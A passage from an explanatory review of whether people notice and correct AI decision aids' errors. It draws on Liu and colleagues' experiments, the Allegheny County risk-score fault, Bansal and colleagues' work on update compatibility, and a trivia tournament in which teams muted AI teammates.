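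| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Participants could see that a defendant was young or a biography was short. Liu and colleagues do not mention any warning that the AI had not been trained on such cases, so participants would have had to work that out themselves.

In the two defendant tasks, reoffending and pretrial, people's answers matched the AI's about ten points less often on unfamiliar cases, which involved young defendants. This was probably because the AI's predictions for young defendants differed more from what people would have said anyway, rather than because people noticed the AI doing worse. A sixth of the participants never saw any of the AI's predictions, and their answers also matched the AI's less often on young defendants in both tasks. Of the three groups in the reoffending task who could see the AI's predictions while deciding, only one agreed with the AI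 significantly less on unfamiliar cases.

The overrides didn't clearly become more accurate either. In the pretrial task, people who saw the AI's predictions rejected a larger share of the wrong ones when the defendant was young, but also a larger share of the correct ones. People working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar defendants and about as accurate as it was on unfamiliar ones. Much of this apparent improvement relative to the AI could come from the AI getting worse. Somebody who overrode 30% of predictions at random would finish 11 points below an AI that is 68.4% accurate, but only 3 points below one that is 55% accurate.

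In the profession task, people agreed with the AI slightly more when the biography was short. They rejected fewer correct predictions, and the groups that saw the predictions showed no significant change in how many wrong ones they accepted. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI because a short text gave them little information. If so, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since people without help were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones.

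Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study suggest that participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuition. One interviewee thought drug offences were too minor to suggest that someone would break the terms of release. A person who reasons like this will override for the same reasons whether or not the AI has seen similar cases, so their overrides will improve only if their intuitions happen to suit the new cases.

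Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, which might have helped them find the AI's weak points. In both defendant tasks, they were more likely to call the AI's help useful than people with fixed explanations were. They were no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

### The fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from an accident with Allegheny County's screening tool. The county's child-protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), more than the county can investigate. An investigation burdens a family, but a child can die if the county fails to investigate a real danger. In August 2016 the county began to show its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records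 about everyone involved in the call.

The software predicted each child's risk of removal from home and the risk of another call to the hotline, and it displayed the highest of these scores. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, it flagged the call as a "mandatory" investigation. A worker could close a flagged call only with a supervisor's approval.

Some calls then got the wrong score because the database sometimes returned a zero in place of the true value when the software looked up facts about a family. The county later discovered and disclosed the problem. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 calls up to December 2017 in which workers were free to choose.

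The researchers first checked that workers were using the scores, because a worker who ignored them would seem unaffected by their errors. Before the county introduced the software, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at around 45%, so workers had shifted their attention towards calls with high scores.

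But workers didn't follow the scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. When a call should have had a flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

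Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the software had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls, so they overrode 43% of the wrong flags. If a tenth of the flags were wrong, they overrode about 33% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.3. This probably understates their skill, because a flag counts as "right" here if the software would have shown it with correct data, and a worker may still have had good reasons to reject it.

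#### How strong the evidence is

Because of the fault, trained workers saw false risk scores while deciding whether to protect real children. No ethics board would let researchers do this deliberately. The decisions had consequences, and the workers weren't behaving differently for the sake of an experiment. Planted errors tend to be too obvious, but these were accidental.

The main weakness is that the fault didn't occur at random. Replacing a number with zero changes nothing if the number was already zero, so the fault would mostly have affected families with a long history in the records. Calls about these families may have sounded more serious for reasons unrelated to the score.

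Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the case with a somewhat different set of calls. After adjusting for the correct score, the worker, the month and the type of allegation, they found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. The effect is surprisingly large, because if the fault had been random, workers who corrected for it perfectly would have treated the two kinds of call alike.

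The investigations' findings suggest a reason. Among calls that workers sent for investigation, the odds that the county offered the family services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high for these calls as for calls with an accurate score. These calls were probably more serious than even the correct score indicated, and the workers seem to have recognised this. That is good evidence of their judgement, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the scoring error they corrected.

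The reanalysis also found a slight tendency to defer to the flag. When a call was missing a flag it should have had, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower, other things being equal. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

#### What else the workers could see

Call workers had heard the allegation themselves and could open the county's records, which were still correct. They had also done this job for years without a score, so they knew how to read a family's file. They could therefore decide well without realising the software was faulty, just by giving weight to what they had heard and read.

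The screen showed neither the reasons for the score nor the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing those facts might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have spotted a zero where the file listed several earlier investigations. It might equally have led workers to rely on the displayed facts and stop opening the file, and they would then have missed more errors.

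Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing recommendations that Maryland court staff had miscalculated. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly lenient, but discounted ones that were mistakenly harsh. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. In both places people corrected errors more readily in one direction, perhaps because they minded one kind of mistake more than the other.

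### Updates that move the errors

An AI can also become more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays, all among the 200 taken on a portable machine. A radiologist who has learned this carefully rereads every portable X-ray, corrects the 100 errors and accepts the AI's other 900 readings, so all 1,000 final readings are right.

The developer then releases a new version that makes only 50 errors, but they are all on children's X-rays from the main machine. The radiologist goes on rereading the portable X-rays and accepting the others:

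| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 95% |
| Override rate | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the final readings | 100% | 95% |

Her own experience will mislead her. She checks 200 X-rays, finds no errors, correctly concludes that the AI has improved, and may then check less. But the 50 new errors are all among the X-rays she doesn't reread, so she will learn of them only if a patient comes back or a colleague notices.

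*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, describes this problem as a trade-off between performance and compatibility. An update is compatible if what users have learned about when to trust the AI remains true. If the developer had instead fixed half the errors on portable X-rays and introduced no new ones, the AI would also have been 95% accurate, and the radiologist's habits would still have worked perfectly.

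A developer can measure compatibility by running both versions on the same cases and counting the ones that the old version got right but the new one gets wrong. In the example, the new version gets 50 of the old version's 900 correct cases wrong. The developer should then tell users which cases these are, because reporting only that accuracy rose from 90% to 95% would encourage the radiologist to relax. The problem is probably worse for products that change often. Experienced users of coding agents, for instance, may have to relearn when to interrupt each new model.

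### Learning over many rounds

Most of these participants worked with one AI for a single session. *AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 experienced trivia players through 24 competitive matches, in which their teams chose from 16 AI teammates. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames, so they had to learn which ones to trust by watching them play.

In one part of the game, an AI could answer without asking its team. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and its chance to answer the question. The team could then mute the AI for the rest of the game. Muting switches a system off rather than overriding it, but it shows how quickly people act on evidence that a system is performing badly.

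An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. These teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily and lost the benefit of their correct answers.

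The teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost them points. They made another 18% too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20. Some delay is unavoidable, because the ideal moment depends on answers that the AI hasn't given yet.

In another part of the game, players gave their own answer, saw two AIs' answers and then agreed on a final one. Errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, which the researchers attribute to practice. Practice may explain part of the drop, but the tournament ended with knockout matches, so the weaker teams had been eliminated by the last rounds. The questions also had a different theme in each game. Following the same teams on questions of equal difficulty would show how much they had learned.

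### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that could affect whether people adjust.

| | Physicians | Crowd workers | Trivia players | Call workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Every patient's recovery, at once | None after the practice cases | Every answer marked at once | At best, findings on calls they sent on |
| Information besides the AI's output | None | The same facts the AI used | Their own knowledge | The call and the full records |
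| Relevant expertise | Little | Little | High | High |
| Stakes | Imaginary patients | Imaginary decisions | A competition | Children's safety |
| Length | 60 decisions | 20 decisions | Repeated games of 20 rounds | 17 months of work |

How well people adjust seems to depend less on how much feedback they get than on whether it shows an error directly. The physicians received feedback on every decision and still misjudged the labels, while the call workers did well with very little. When one AI in the trivia tournament answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. A physician who sees one patient recover learns almost nothing about the AI, and has to compare treated patients across the two labels to discover that it is wrong.

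People can use simpler feedback well. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured how much laypeople said they trusted a model and how often they changed their predictions to match it. It varied the accuracy people were told to expect and the accuracy they observed, and both affected trust.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that, without feedback, people rely on an AI more if it agrees with them on other cases where they feel sure. Agreement is a poor guide when people are confidently wrong. In the trivia tournament, teams that had started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one 64.5% of the time if one of their two AIs had made the same mistake.

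Independent information fits the results better. The call workers and the trivia players had it, and they did best. The physicians could check the label only against the recoveries. Liu and colleagues' participants had only the facts that the AI used, and they had less information than the AI about how to weigh them. People with independent information can also respond to a change they haven't noticed, as the call workers could.

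Fogliato and colleagues review similar findings from research on shops and pricing. Managers' overrides of automated systems often reduced performance, but helped where managers knew something the system ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the store. The review also cites Kesavan and Kushwaha, who ran a field experiment with merchants in the automotive industry and concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of letting managers override data-driven tools. The effect of overrides may still vary between groups of decisions. Merchants' overrides would probably help most with products too new to have a sales history, and least with established products whose sales the system has tracked for years. A single average for all products could hide this difference.

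Expertise probably helps only if it gives people something to check the AI against. The physicians' training didn't help them with an invented disease. The call workers could use theirs, but they had acquired it before the county introduced the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start with the score on their screens will learn to read a family's file as well as earlier workers did. If they don't, the same fault could do much more damage ten years later, even if workers can still see the same records.

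High stakes may also have made the call workers more careful. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people defer less to automation when they are accountable for the result, and more when they are short of time or the task is complex. But stakes can also change how often people override the AI for reasons unrelated to its errors. For example, judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain.

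People's behaviour can also change when the AI hasn't. Riley notes that where risk assessments reduce how many people courts jail before trial, the effect shrinks, sometimes within months. Virginia's pretrial officers override risk assessments partly for moral, political and professional reasons, which can change even if the assessments' accuracy doesn't.

Comparing four studies that differ in almost everything can't separate these explanations. An experiment could, by randomly assigning people to four groups and lowering the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% halfway through. One group would learn the right answer after each decision, another would get a case file with facts the AI lacks, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. If independent information matters most, people with only the case file should catch a larger share of the AI's errors after the drop than people with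 only feedback. Their lead should appear from the first few errors, because they can correct the AI without first discovering that it has got worse.
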